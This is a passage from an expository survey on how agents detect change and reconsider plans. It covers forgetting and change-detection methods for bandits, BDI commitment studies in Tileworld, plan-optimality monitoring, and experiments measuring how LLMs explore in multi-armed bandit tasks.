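where ϒ is the number of changes and *C* depends on the gap between the options. The two terms balance when τ is proportional to √(*T* log *T*/ϒ), and regret is then of order √(ϒ*T* log *T*), close to the best possible rate. With rewards between 0 and 1, 10,000 rounds and two changes, their formula gives a window of about 430 rounds.

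To choose that window, the agent must know roughly how many changes to expect. If changes occur at a constant rate, the window has to stay short however long the run lasts, and the upper bound on regret grows in proportion to time.

*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) applies forgetting to a router, which sends each request to one of several large language models. Providers change their models' quality and prices, sometimes without notice, and the router observes quality only for the model it picks. An observation loses about 63% of its weight after 333 requests. The router also raises its uncertainty about idle models directly, because ordinary forgetting may be too slow. It caps this increase at about fourteen times the normal bonus, since otherwise it would eventually choose an expensive idle model regardless of price. In tests with three models and 1,824 prompts, the router gained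 up to 0.071 in quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, when prices or quality shifted. The design departs from the standard assumptions in ways that invalidate the formal guarantees, so these tests are the only support for it.

### Testing for a change

Active methods keep all their data until a statistical test indicates a change, and then start again. The classic test is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page proposed in the 1950s. The agent keeps a score *W* that starts at 0. After each observation *x*, it updates the score:

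*W* ← max(0, *W* + log(*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*)))

Here *f*₀ is the distribution of rewards before the change and *f*₁ the distribution after it. The agent declares a change when *W* reaches a threshold *b*.

Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and their mean may rise from 0 to 0.5. Each observed reward *x* then adds 0.5*x* − 0.125 to the score. Before the change, this is −0.125 on average, and the score stays near 0 because negative scores are reset to 0. After the change, it is +0.125 on average, so the score climbs. Without the reset, 1,000 observations before the change would take the score to about −125, and the agent would need about 1,000 more after the change to get back to 0.

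Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain how to set the threshold. If *b* is the natural logarithm of some number, false alarms will be at least that many samples apart on average. For 10,000 samples between false alarms, *b* is ln(10,000), or 9.21. The score climbs by 0.125 per sample after a change, so the detection delay, the time between the change and the agent's recognition of it, is about 9.21/0.125 = 74 samples. The same calculation gives these approximate delays for other settings:

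| Shift in the mean | 1,000 samples between false alarms | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 standard deviations | 221 | 295 | 368 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 74 | 92 |
| 1 | 14 | 18 | 23 |

With CUSUM, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 18 samples to the delay in detecting a shift of half a standard deviation. Halving the shift quadruples the delay. CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms, so no other test can avoid this tradeoff.

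CUSUM requires the agent to know how rewards will be distributed after the change, which it usually doesn't. A generalized likelihood ratio test estimates this from the data. The agent considers every point at which to split its history in two, and measures how much better two separate averages fit the data than one. For normal rewards with variance 1, splitting *n* observations after the *k*th gives a score of *k*(*n* − *k*)*d*²/(2*n*), where *d* is the difference between the two averages. The agent declares a change if any split scores above a threshold. When false alarms are very rare, this test detects changes about as fast as CUSUM, but the agent has to store its history.

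The agent also needs enough data from before the change. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of log(*n*^{3/2}/δ), with δ equal to 1/√*T*. In a run of 50,000 rounds, an agent with 1,000 observations before a shift of half a standard deviation needs about 147 after it to pass this threshold. With only 100 observations before the shift, the true split scores at most 12.5 without noise, while the threshold is already above 13. This agent will probably miss the change however long it keeps sampling, because its estimate of the average before the change is too imprecise.

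After an alarm, the agent discards its estimates and explores again. In *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, Liu, Lee and Shroff (2017) combined CUSUM with upper confidence bounds in this way and reduced regret on click data from Yahoo web pages. But a false alarm makes the agent discard estimates that were still good. *A Near-Optimal Change-Detection Based Algorithm for Piecewise-Stationary Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2019) attributes the regret of such a method when nothing changes to false alarms, the sampling that the detector requires, and ordinary exploration.

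### How often to try a neglected option

The 74 samples must all come from the option that changed. An agent that uses that option on 95% of its steps collects them in about 78 steps, while an agent that uses it on 5% of its steps needs about 1,470. An agent that never tries the option will never detect the change.

Detection methods therefore rely on forced exploration, which means sampling apparently inferior options on a schedule so that changes in them can show up. Suppose a neglected option is a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the favourite for 10,000 steps, and then improves by half a standard deviation, so that it is a quarter better. Every step on the wrong option now loses the same amount, whether it falls before or after the change. The number of wrong steps depends on how often the agent tries the neglected option:

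| Share of steps on the neglected option | Wrong steps before the change | Steps until detection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 7,370 | 7,470 |
| 5% | 500 | 1,470 | 1,970 |
| 8.6% | 860 | 860 | 1,720 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 370 | 2,370 |

The best share here is √(74/10,000), or 8.6%, and the smallest total is 2√(74 × 10,000). If *N* such changes are spread evenly over *T* steps, the total is 2√(74*NT*), which is where the √(*NT*) in the known regret rates comes from. If a step on the wrong option loses ten times as much after the change as before it, the best share rises to about 27%.

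An agent that always uses a fixed share of its samples to check for change wastes samples when there is no sign of one. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a rule that keeps a running probability that a change has occurred. While this probability is below a threshold, the agent takes no observations, and the probability gradually rises because a change could have happened in the meantime. Once it passes the threshold, the agent observes until the probability either falls back below it or rises high enough for an alarm. The stronger the evidence that nothing has changed, the longer the agent pauses. With normally distributed observations and moderate false-alarm probabilities, the rule cut the number of observations before the change by more than half, and its detection delay stayed within 10% of the delay with continuous observation. It did substantially better than skipping a fixed share of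 observations.

### Putting the parts together

Gerogiannis and colleagues combine these pieces in a framework called Detection Augmented Learning (DAL), which has a detector, a forced exploration schedule and a learner. The learner can be almost any bandit algorithm designed for a world that doesn't change.

DAL starts with a small set of probing actions, chosen so that any change large enough to detect will alter the average reward of at least one of them. In a problem where rewards depend linearly on ten features, ten suitable actions are enough even if the agent can choose among 100. The agent plays each probing action once, sends the results to the detector, and lets the learner choose actions for a long stretch before repeating the cycle. When the detector finds a change in any monitored average, DAL resets the learner completely and clears the detector's history.

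The guarantee compares DAL with a learner that somebody restarts at exactly the right moments. If *R*(*n*) limits the learner's regret over *n* rounds without changes, then with *N* changes DAL's regret is at most of order

(*N* + 1) *R*(*T*/(*N* + 1)) + Δ√(*P*(*N* + 1)*T*)

apart from logarithmic factors, where *P* is the number of probing actions and Δ is the largest gap in average reward. The first term is the regret of the perfectly restarted learner, and the second pays for probing. If *R*(*n*) grows like √*n*, both terms grow like √((*N* + 1)*T*). DAL doesn't need to know the number, timing or size of the changes. However, the theorem assumes that every change is detectable through the probing actions, and that changes are far enough apart to collect sufficient samples before and after each one.

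The second condition is hard to meet because, for 50,000 rounds and ten probing actions, the theorem's schedule has a first cycle of about 166,000 rounds, and the first change must come later than that. The guarantee therefore cannot apply to the 50,000-round linear problems on which Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DAL. On this schedule, the agent probes each action once at the start and usually not again until a restart. In problems with a finite set of actions, the tested version also sent the learner's own observations to the detector, so those results provide little evidence about forced exploration.

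Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DAL on nine kinds of bandit problem, with about 9, 76 or 660 changes on average, and it had lower regret than competing methods. Its advantage shrank when changes were frequent because it missed more of them. On nine real datasets, including stock prices, clicks and clinical trials, it was the best method or close to it. They also report that an earlier general-purpose method, MASTER, sets its thresholds too high to detect changes in runs of practical length, and that its published proof contains an error.

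DAL handled slow drift better than its design might suggest. When the hidden parameters moved by tiny random steps, a leading forgetting method had 3.4 to 7.3 times DAL's regret in two of the three problems tested, even though the forgetting method received the true amount of variation in advance. With faster drift, the forgetting method had lower regret than DAL in two of the three problems. Under slow drift, the world is nearly stable for long stretches, and DAL restarts when the accumulated shift becomes large enough. Fast drift makes DAL's estimates wrong before its detector has enough evidence to trigger a restart.

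In a separate test, the detector used only data from the probes. Gerogiannis and colleagues compared probing in a fixed order with a rule that gives more probes to actions whose results already suggest a change. In runs of 50,000 rounds, the detector found 6.3 of 9.3 changes with the second rule instead of 5.1, and the average delay fell from 1,624 rounds to 1,030, but regret was about the same. In runs of a million rounds, the second rule cut the delay from 7,482 rounds to 3,288 and regret by 13%. The average delays count only the changes that the detector found.

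### Noise or a new situation

An agent can also keep a graded belief about which situation it is in, rather than rely on a detector's yes-or-no answer. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, do this by tracking the run length, which is the time since the last change. After each observation, the current run either continues or, with a probability called the hazard rate, ends and a new one begins. For each possible run length, the agent checks how well the data since that supposed change predict the latest observation, then shifts its belief towards the run lengths that predicted it well.

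Suppose the nightly import normally fails on one night in twenty because of timeouts, and the underlying situation changes about once in 250 nights. After a change, the agent has no idea how often imports will fail. It would then give the first failure a probability of 1/2, a second in a row 2/3 and a third 3/4, because it learns from each failure. In the ordinary situation, the probability stays at 5% each night. The agent therefore puts the probability that something has changed at about 4% after one failure, 37% after two in a row and 90% after three. Rerunning the import is sensible after the first failure, but by the third the agent should be investigating.

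The conclusion depends on how noisy the agent expects the ordinary situation to be. If timeouts normally stopped the import on half of all nights, the agent would still put the probability of a change below 2% after three failures in a row. In a 2005 model of attention, the neuroscientists Angela Yu and Peter Dayan used the term *expected uncertainty* for the unreliability an agent already knows about. *Unexpected uncertainty* arises when observations differ from predictions by more than this unreliability can explain, which suggests that the context has changed. High expected uncertainty should therefore make an agent slower to conclude that it is in a new situation.

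Adams and MacKay ran their algorithm on measurements taken while drilling a well, on daily stock returns from 1972 to 1975, and on the dates of coal mining disasters. In the well data, the changes it inferred matched the visible jumps. Right after each jump, its predictions became less certain because it had few observations since the jump. This uncertainty makes it worthwhile to gather information again. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) uses the same beliefs to choose actions, so an agent that suspects a recent change explores more.

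When an agent already knows the possible contexts, the calculation is shorter. Suppose it is 95% sure that it is in context A (odds of 19 to 1) and then makes three independent observations, each three times as likely in context B as in A. Its confidence in A falls to 86%, then 68%, then 41%. In the earlier example of plans A and B, a check that lowered the payoff by 1 was worth making when confidence was between 25% and about 83%. The agent should therefore carry on after the first observation and check after the second. Any one of these observations alone would only lower its confidence to 86%, which is too high to justify a check, so an agent that dismisses each observation before considering the next will never check.

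The observations must be independent. Three error lines produced by the same timeout count as one observation, so the agent should still be 86% confident after reading them.

An agent's confidence can also fall without new evidence. If a login has a 1% chance of expiring at each step, an agent that was 95% sure it worked should be only about 57% sure after 50 steps without using it. Elapsed time is therefore a good reason to recheck a fact that can expire.

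### Which changes justify re-entry

Many changes do not affect what the agent should do. If the agent's preferred option gives a reward of 0.7 and another option's reward falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the agent should keep choosing the first. DAL resets its learner after detecting any shift in a monitored average, so it would waste time relearning an answer that had not changed.

Newer theory counts fewer changes. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2022) presents a method called ArmSwitch, whose regret depends on how many times the identity of the best option changes and not on how many times rewards change. The rates below leave out logarithmic factors, and *K* is the number of options:

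| Method | Regret | Changes that count |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting or sliding window | √(ϒ*T*) | Every abrupt change in rewards |
| DAL with a √*n* learner | √((*N* + 1)*T*) | Every change, if detectable and well separated |
| ArmSwitch | √(*K*(*S* + 1)*T*) | Only the *S* changes in which option is best |

Even a change in the best option may not matter. *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (2021) calls an option safe as long as it has not accumulated significant regret over any stretch of rounds, and counts a significant shift only when no safe option remains. Regret is significant roughly when it exceeds the square root of the number of rounds in the stretch. If the agent's option falls 0.05 behind a new best option for 100 rounds, it loses 5, which is less than √100 = 10. The loss becomes significant only after about 400 rounds (ignoring constants). Random variation in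 total reward also grows with the square root of time, so the agent could not reliably detect a smaller loss.

In *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits*, Peng (2026) studies groups of agents that must choose one option together, such as a pricing system that covers several regions. Suppose one region's customers move towards the first option while another region's customers move equally far towards the second. The average doesn't change, so neither does the best common choice. Peng constructs a case in which this happens repeatedly, and proves that agents required to reset after such local changes incur a loss that grows with the number of changes, even though the right decision stays the same. The proof covers only methods that must reset, so it does not show that every change detector has this problem.

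An agent usually cannot tell in advance whether a change matters, and finding out may itself require more information. Peng's solution checks in two stages. At regular intervals, the agents make a small, balanced comparison of all the options, using only new data. If it suggests that the current choice may no longer be best, they run a full comparison, and they switch only if that confirms it. This tests the decision directly. The import agent could similarly fetch one small file from the supplier before continuing with the parser. A successful fetch would show that the login still works, and the agent could ignore any change in the server's welcome message. If the fetch failed, the agent would have a good reason to stop and investigate.

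### Where text and tools differ

These models describe long runs of similar choices with numerical rewards. A test that needs 74 samples is useless to an agent that stops after 25 steps. But one piece of text can be much stronger evidence than one reward. If an error message is 10,000 times as likely when the login has expired as when it hasn't, it adds 9.21 to a CUSUM score and reaches the threshold on its own. For an agent that uses tools, most of the detection delay may come from waiting to make the right query. The agent can therefore still miss a change in an option it neglects, even when very few observations would be enough to detect it.

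Deciding what to monitor is also harder. DAL builds its set of probing actions from a known relationship between actions and rewards, but nobody can list all the facts that might overturn a software repair, or state how likely each log message would be under every possible cause. Adams and MacKay's model suggests a partial answer, because it always assigns some probability to a new situation whose properties the agent doesn't know. An agent that considers only two causes, such as a changed file format and a network timeout, has to attribute every unexpected result to one of them.

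Theorists usually assume that changes happen independently of the agent's actions. Peng, for example, fixes the whole path of average rewards before the run begins. But a coding agent changes its own environment with every edit, so a new error might come from the supplier or from the agent's last step, and each cause requires a different check.

Restarting is also simpler in a bandit problem, where the agent only has to delete some averages. An LLM agent that concludes its theory was wrong still has the theory in its context, along with the reasoning built on it, and any files it has rewritten stay rewritten. It may have to undo work before it can investigate properly, so returning to gathering information takes more effort as the run goes on.

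## Simulations of agents that reconsider their plans

Bandit models measure the reward an agent loses but leave out the time it spends thinking. Robots and programs take time to work out what to do, and the world can change in the meantime. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers studied how an agent with limited computing power should divide its time between acting and reconsidering, and they built simulated worlds to test their answers.

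### Plans as a limit on thinking

Much of this work used the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. An agent's beliefs are its information about the world, its desires are the outcomes it prefers, and its intentions are the outcomes it has committed to bringing about. In each cycle, the agent observes the world, updates its beliefs and decides whether to reconsider its intentions. If it reconsiders, it lists its options, chooses among them and makes a new plan if the old one no longer fits. Either way, it then carries out the next action. *Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999) mentions BDI systems that monitored spacecraft and managed aircraft arriving at an airport.

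Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, argued that an agent with limited computing power needs plans it does not reopen at every step. Deliberation takes time, and the longer it lasts, the more likely it is that the facts the agent started from have changed. Plans reduce the amount of deliberation needed. For example, someone who has decided to read a certain book today only has to choose between borrowing and buying it, and can ignore any option that conflicts with that plan. That benefit disappears if the person keeps reconsidering whether to read the book.

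In their design, a quick filter discards options that conflict with existing plans before the agent deliberates. An override lists conditions important enough to make the agent reconsider anyway. In the import example, a refused login would be a sensible override condition. When one of these conditions is met, the agent deliberates, but it may still keep its plan.

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when a conflicting option makes it reconsider, and bold when it carries on regardless. Their example is Rosie, a robot that has come to replace the picture tube in a faulty computer terminal:

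| What Rosie finds | Rosie's response | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, the deliberation costs more than it gains |
| The old tube is repairable but near the end of its life | Reconsiders and replaces it as planned | No, nothing changes |
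| There is a spare tube on site, worse than the one Rosie brought | Carries on | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing them is easy | Carries on | No |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would delay important work | Carries on | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie uses the inferior tube but was still right not to stop and compare. Bratman and colleagues argue that no design can always get these cases right, because making the override less sensitive avoids some useless deliberation but misses more good opportunities. If a robot could tell in advance which deliberations would lead to a worthwhile change, it could make the change without deliberating. A designer can still tune the override to the stakes. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should usually reconsider when a way to avoid using one turns up. If two tubes are nearly identical, Rosie should ignore the choice between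 them.

### Three kinds of commitment

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, distinguished three kinds of commitment by what makes an agent drop an intention. An agent with *blind* commitment keeps an intention until it believes the intention has been achieved. An agent with *single-minded* commitment also drops the intention if it comes to believe that success is impossible. An agent with *open-minded* commitment keeps the intention only as long as the outcome remains one of its goals.

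Suppose the import agent intends to load the supplier's records. If the supplier goes out of business and deletes its files, a blindly committed agent keeps trying, while a single-minded one stops. If the company decides it no longer needs the records, an open-minded agent stops too, but a single-minded one continues because the import is still possible.

These definitions concern what the agent believes but don't specify how often it should check those beliefs. Even a single-minded agent can therefore keep following a plan because of an outdated belief.

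### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Tileworld, which Pollack and Ringuette introduced in 1990, is a simulated grid on which an agent carries tiles to holes and avoids obstacles. Objects appear and disappear at rates the researcher sets. The hole an agent is heading for may disappear while it reconsiders its plan, but an agent that never reconsiders may miss a better hole.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of the Tileworld simulation to compare levels of commitment. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how long planning took, and how much of a plan the agent carried out before reconsidering. They measured effectiveness as the share of available points the agent collected. Bold agents, which carried out more of a plan before reconsidering, did better when the world changed slowly. Cautious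 agents, which reconsidered sooner, tended to do better when it changed quickly.

Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, which gave the agent more to deliberate about because it also had to manage fuel and earned more for matching a tile's shape to the hole. The experiment covered 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it noticed.

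The most committed agent had the higher average score at every rate of change. For some of the rates, the table gives the *t* statistic, which is the difference between the two agents' averages divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Rate of change | *t* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 7.0 |
| 40 | 3.2 |
| 60 | 0.7 |

The difference between the agents' scores rose, peaked and fell, as did the *t* statistic, which also depends on how consistent the scores are. Pollack explains this by two competing effects. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has time to consider them all, so commitment saves little time. As the world speeds up, deliberation uses more of the time available for acting, and commitment becomes more valuable. At still higher speeds, the agent completes so few tasks that each missed opportunity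 matters more. At the fastest rate, both agents scored very poorly.

*Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) found conditions in which a cautious agent did better than a bold one. The agents moved around a 20-by-20 grid and earned points by reaching holes. The bold agent replanned only after finishing a plan, and the cautious agent replanned before every action. Making a plan took 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps, and dynamism, the speed of the world relative to the agent, ranged from 1 to 80. Each condition had 25 trials of 15,000 steps. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better at low dynamism, and the cautious agent overtook it at a dynamism of about 28. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent suffered most, because it spent those steps planning before every move.

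Cautious agents probably did worse in Pollack's experiment because deliberation took time there. It is harder to see why replanning that takes no time should hurt the cautious agent in a slowly changing world. One possible reason is that the agent always chose the nearest hole, so replanning could make it turn aside and lose progress towards a hole it had nearly reached. In that case, the agent would have done worse because it deliberated poorly, not because it deliberated too much.

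### Reconsideration as a decision

Bold and cautious agents both follow fixed policies. Wooldridge and Parsons instead gave the agent a separate control function that chooses between deliberating and acting. As Parsons and colleagues summarise their standard, an optimal agent deliberates if and only if doing so would change its intentions. By this standard, Rosie was right to stop and consider repairing the tube, because the plan changed. But the gain was too small to justify the delay, so the standard needs to include the time deliberation takes.

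Schut and Wooldridge include it by adapting a model by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, which treats deliberation as one more action with a value of its own:

value of deliberating = (expected utility of the action chosen after deliberating − utility of the current next action) − cost of the time it takes

The agent deliberates if the net value of doing so is positive. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that deliberation will lead to an action worth 5 more, and otherwise the agent will keep its plan. The expected gain is 0.5, so deliberating is worthwhile if it uses resources worth 0.3, but not if they are worth 0.7. The value of information is calculated in the same way.

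The agent cannot know what deliberation will produce until it has deliberated, so it needs an estimate. In Tileworld, Schut and Wooldridge told the agent how often holes appeared, but not when or where. It carried on with its plan as long as

distance to its chosen hole < average distance to a point on the grid / expected number of new holes since it last deliberated

If the average distance is 10, an agent 5 steps from its hole deliberates once it expects more than two new holes, while an agent 1 step away waits until it expects more than ten. An agent therefore becomes more committed as it gets closer to finishing, which makes sense because little work remains.

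When planning took no time, this adaptive agent was more effective than both the bold and the cautious agent at every level of dynamism. As planning became slower, its effectiveness fell to about that of the bold agent. Schut and Wooldridge still judge it better because it made far fewer moves. But that matters only if there is a reason to limit moves, and the agent may have moved less partly because it spent time planning.

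The adaptive agent also reconsidered sooner when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more holes appear while the agent is planning, so its plan goes out of date faster. Their Tileworld rule leaves out what the agent loses by deliberating, even though their general formula includes it. A rule that subtracted this loss might have made the agent reconsider less often, and might have kept more of its advantage.

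Parsons and colleagues simulated a robot, Milou, that reconsidered its plan when its confidence in the plan fell. Milou had to fetch potato crisps from rooms A and B and take them to a laboratory. Its navigation system rated the adequacy of the current plan from 0 to 1, based on how good the route was, whether the plan's preconditions held, and whether the robot's behaviours conflicted. When Milou found the main door to A closed, adequacy fell to 0. The navigation system found another route through a cluttered corridor but rated it only 0.2, so Milou reconsidered and went to B first. When Milou returned, the door was still closed and adequacy dropped again, but there was no other room left to visit, so Milou kept its intention and took the corridor.

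The same trigger led to a useful change the first time and no change the second. Low adequacy means the current plan has become worse, but whether to switch also depends on the alternatives. Parsons and colleagues ran only this one simulated example, and they acknowledge that Milou's deliberator could not notice new opportunities, such as a door that opens onto a shortcut.

Looking for such opportunities can take too much computation. *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough on some dimension that takes almost no computation to assess. An import agent could estimate the number of calls each repair would need, and compare the repairs in full only if one looked much shorter.

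### Monitoring whether a plan is still the best one

A plan can still work after a better one becomes available. In *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, Fritz and McIlraith (2007) distinguish a plan's validity (whether it will still reach the goal) from its optimality (whether it is still the best way to do so). Systems had monitored validity since the early 1970s by storing the conditions that each step required. Fritz and McIlraith also store the conditions on which the choice of plan depended.

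During planning, their method searches possible sequences of actions, chooses the lowest-cost one that reaches the goal, and keeps a list of the alternatives it rejected. For each step of the chosen plan, it works backwards through the remaining actions to find which current facts determine whether they will succeed and how much they will cost. It does the same for each alternative. If the world later differs from what the planner predicted, the agent recalculates only the conditions and costs that involve the changed facts. It makes a new plan if the old one no longer works, or if a possible alternative now appears to have a lower cost.

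In one of their examples, an agent has to choose a market. Suppose it needs 10 items (the numbers here are invented). Market 1 costs 20 to visit and charges 5 per item, for a total of 70. Market 2 costs 40 to visit and charges 4 per item, for a total of 80. The agent sets off for Market 1. If the order then grows to 30 items, Market 1 costs 170 and Market 2 costs 160. The original plan still works, so a validity monitor would do nothing, but the agent should switch. If the price of an unrelated product changes, the agent can ignore it because none of its stored costs depend on that price.

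Fritz and McIlraith tested the method on nine problems of this shopping kind, changing one fact at a time to create 2,574 cases:

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| The monitor confirmed that the plan was still optimal | 1,785 |
| The plan no longer worked | 105 |
| The monitor called for a new plan, but the old one was still optimal | 340 |
| The monitor called for a new plan, and a better one existed | 344 |

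The agent needed a different plan in 449 cases, and a monitor that checked only whether the current plan was still valid would have caught 105 of them. An agent that replanned after every change would have done so unnecessarily in 2,125 cases, or 83%. The method was on average about 209 times faster than replanning, and slower in only eight cases. It gave 340 false alarms because the planner had not worked out every alternative in full and used optimistic estimates of the remaining costs, which made some alternatives look better than they were.

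The results depend on an accurate model of every action and on knowing the current state of the world. If each observation uses resources, the agent must also decide which conditions to check. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* bases this decision on the probability that each condition will fail, the loss from acting after it has failed, and the value of the best alternative at each point.

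### Applying this to the data import

Suppose the supplier really has changed its file format. The import agent can rewrite the parser in 30 calls. It could also switch to an older feed that still uses the previous format, which would take only 8 calls, but the supplier's website lists that feed as closed. The agent chooses the rewrite and stores the facts behind its choice:

| Stored fact | Role | If it changes |
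|---|---|---|
| The server accepts the login | Both repairs need it | Stop and restore access |
| The new files match the sample the agent read | The rewrite needs it | Read a new sample before continuing |
| The older feed is closed | It ruled out the shorter repair | Compare 8 calls with the calls left in the rewrite |

If the older feed reopens 10 calls into the rewrite, the rewrite needs 20 more, so switching saves 12 calls. If it reopens after 25 calls, the rewrite needs 5 more and the agent should finish it. The new parser would work in either case, so an agent that checked only whether its plan would still work would never make this comparison.

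Writing the list may also help before anything changes. In the original example, the credential had already expired when the agent chose its plan. An agent that listed a working login as a requirement would have had a reason to test it before starting the rewrite. This only works if the agent thinks of the login. Fritz and McIlraith's planner derives its conditions from a complete model, whereas an LLM agent has to work out for itself what its plan depends on.

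### What carries over to LLM agents

The dynamism of 28 at which cautious agents began to outperform bold ones applies only to one kind of grid and has no direct meaning for software repair. The idea of weighing the expected gain from deliberation against the resources it uses still applies, but both quantities are different for an LLM agent.

An LLM agent can often reconsider its plan with little extra effort. It already writes a thought at most steps, and asking whether the plan still makes sense may take a few more sentences. If its environment doesn't change in the meantime, the agent uses time and computation but misses no opportunities, so frequent reconsideration is less wasteful than it was for the cautious agents in Tileworld. Longer deliberation and longer contexts take more time and computation, and in some live systems the delay does damage.

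Errors in deliberation probably matter more. Schut and Wooldridge assumed that deliberation always found the nearest hole and the shortest path to it, but an LLM agent may reconsider a sound plan and abandon it. If this happens in 2% of reconsiderations and the errors are independent, an agent that reconsiders at each of 25 steps has about a 40% chance of dropping a sound plan at least once.

Suppose, as an invented example, that reconsidering a plan uses as much computation as 0.2 calls, replacing a bad plan saves 20 calls, and abandoning a good one wastes 15. With perfect deliberation, the agent should reconsider when the chance that its plan is wrong exceeds 1%. If the agent recognises only 60% of bad plans and wrongly abandons 2% of good ones, the threshold rises to about 4%. If it wrongly abandons 10% of good ones, the threshold rises to about 13%. An unreliable agent should therefore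 wait for stronger evidence that its plan is wrong before reconsidering, even when deliberation takes little computation.

An LLM agent may repeat the same mistake each time it reconsiders, because it rereads the same context. Reconsidering ten times may be little better than reconsidering once if the agent learns nothing new in between.

Schut and Wooldridge's agent could see the whole grid, so it had up-to-date facts whenever it deliberated. The import agent sees only what it queries, so it could reconsider its plan after every edit and still miss the expired login. When something triggers reconsideration, such an agent should usually make a new observation, such as testing the login, before it deliberates again.

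## Experiments with repeated choices and noisy measurements

Researchers who set the payoffs of a bandit problem know which option is best and how well a good strategy would do, so they can measure an LLM agent's errors directly. Several groups have done this since 2024, and they disagree about whether agents gather too little information or too much.

### Early models and five buttons

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a game of repeated choices between five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the other four did so 40% of the time. Before each choice, the model received a prompt describing the game and everything that had happened so far.

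The researchers counted the runs in which a model never pressed the best button in the second half. Over 100 rounds, this happened in 5 of 10 runs for GPT-4 with the plainest prompt, 48% of runs for a greedy algorithm, and 1% for Thompson sampling. Total reward would not have shown the problem, because GPT-4's median reward was higher than Thompson sampling's. Some of its runs had settled on the best button by luck and earned high rewards. Over 500 rounds, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button early in more than 60% of runs, and its average reward was clearly lower than Thompson sampling's.

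The only setup that led to good exploration was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted that it should explore, listed each button's average so far and asked for step-by-step reasoning. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, it abandoned the best button 3% of the time. With a raw list of past results instead of averages, the rate rose to 12%. When GPT-4 had to give a probability for each button, it made the opposite error and kept pressing all five about equally often.

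Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tried to diagnose the models from single choices by showing them a 30-round history and asking for the next button. This doesn't work well, because even a good algorithm's choices depend heavily on the history. An upper-confidence-bound algorithm picked the least-tried button 46% of the time after random histories, but only 9% after histories it had produced itself.

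GPT-4 struggled partly because of arithmetic. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) gave models the complete history of five options and asked only which had the best average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, especially when the history was long or the averages were close. GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, got every case right. Newer models still struggled when the best action depended on a written description of the situation. On that task, GPT-5.2, from December 2025, did worse than a linear regression that was right only about 70% of the time.

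### Greedy choices and copied choices

In *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) studied why Gemma 2, a family of open models Google released in 2024, explores poorly. They tested versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on 64 bandit problems of 50 rounds each.

When given ten buttons, the two larger models tried about 65% of them and the smallest tried 40%. The models rarely tried a new button after the first ten rounds. When they answered without reasoning first, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons. Performance improved greatly when the researchers made the models try every button once at the start, so the models could use the information once they had it.

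Low coverage is not always a mistake. With 20 buttons and 50 rounds, trying each button once uses 40% of the rounds. The two larger models had lower regret than an upper-confidence-bound algorithm in that setting, but higher regret with ten buttons.

Schmied and colleagues also tested whether models repeat the choices in their context. They built histories in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row, then asked for the next choice. The smallest model picked the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The largest did so 14% of the time and usually chose the best button it had seen instead. A small model that has edited a parser twenty times may therefore make another edit mainly because the earlier ones are in its context.

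In a third test, the researchers had the largest model write out the upper-confidence-bound method, calculate each button's score and then act on the result. Its calculations identified the right button in almost nine out of ten steps. In those steps, it pressed the right button 24% of the time, and 64% of the time it pressed the button with the highest score among those it had already tried. Under the paper's definitions, these two choices can differ only when the highest-scoring button is one the model has never pressed, so the model often worked out that it should try a new button but pressed a familiar one.

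Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning, which strengthened the reasoning and choices that had earned the most reward. Both models then had lower regret on new bandit problems. In the smallest model, the share of buttons tried rose by about 12 percentage points after an initial drop, and the habit of copying weakened but did not disappear. Adding a bonus of 1 for each new button tried raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Training the model to imitate 32,000 runs of the upper-confidence-bound algorithm brought its regret close to the algorithm's own.

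### Rigid choices between two planets

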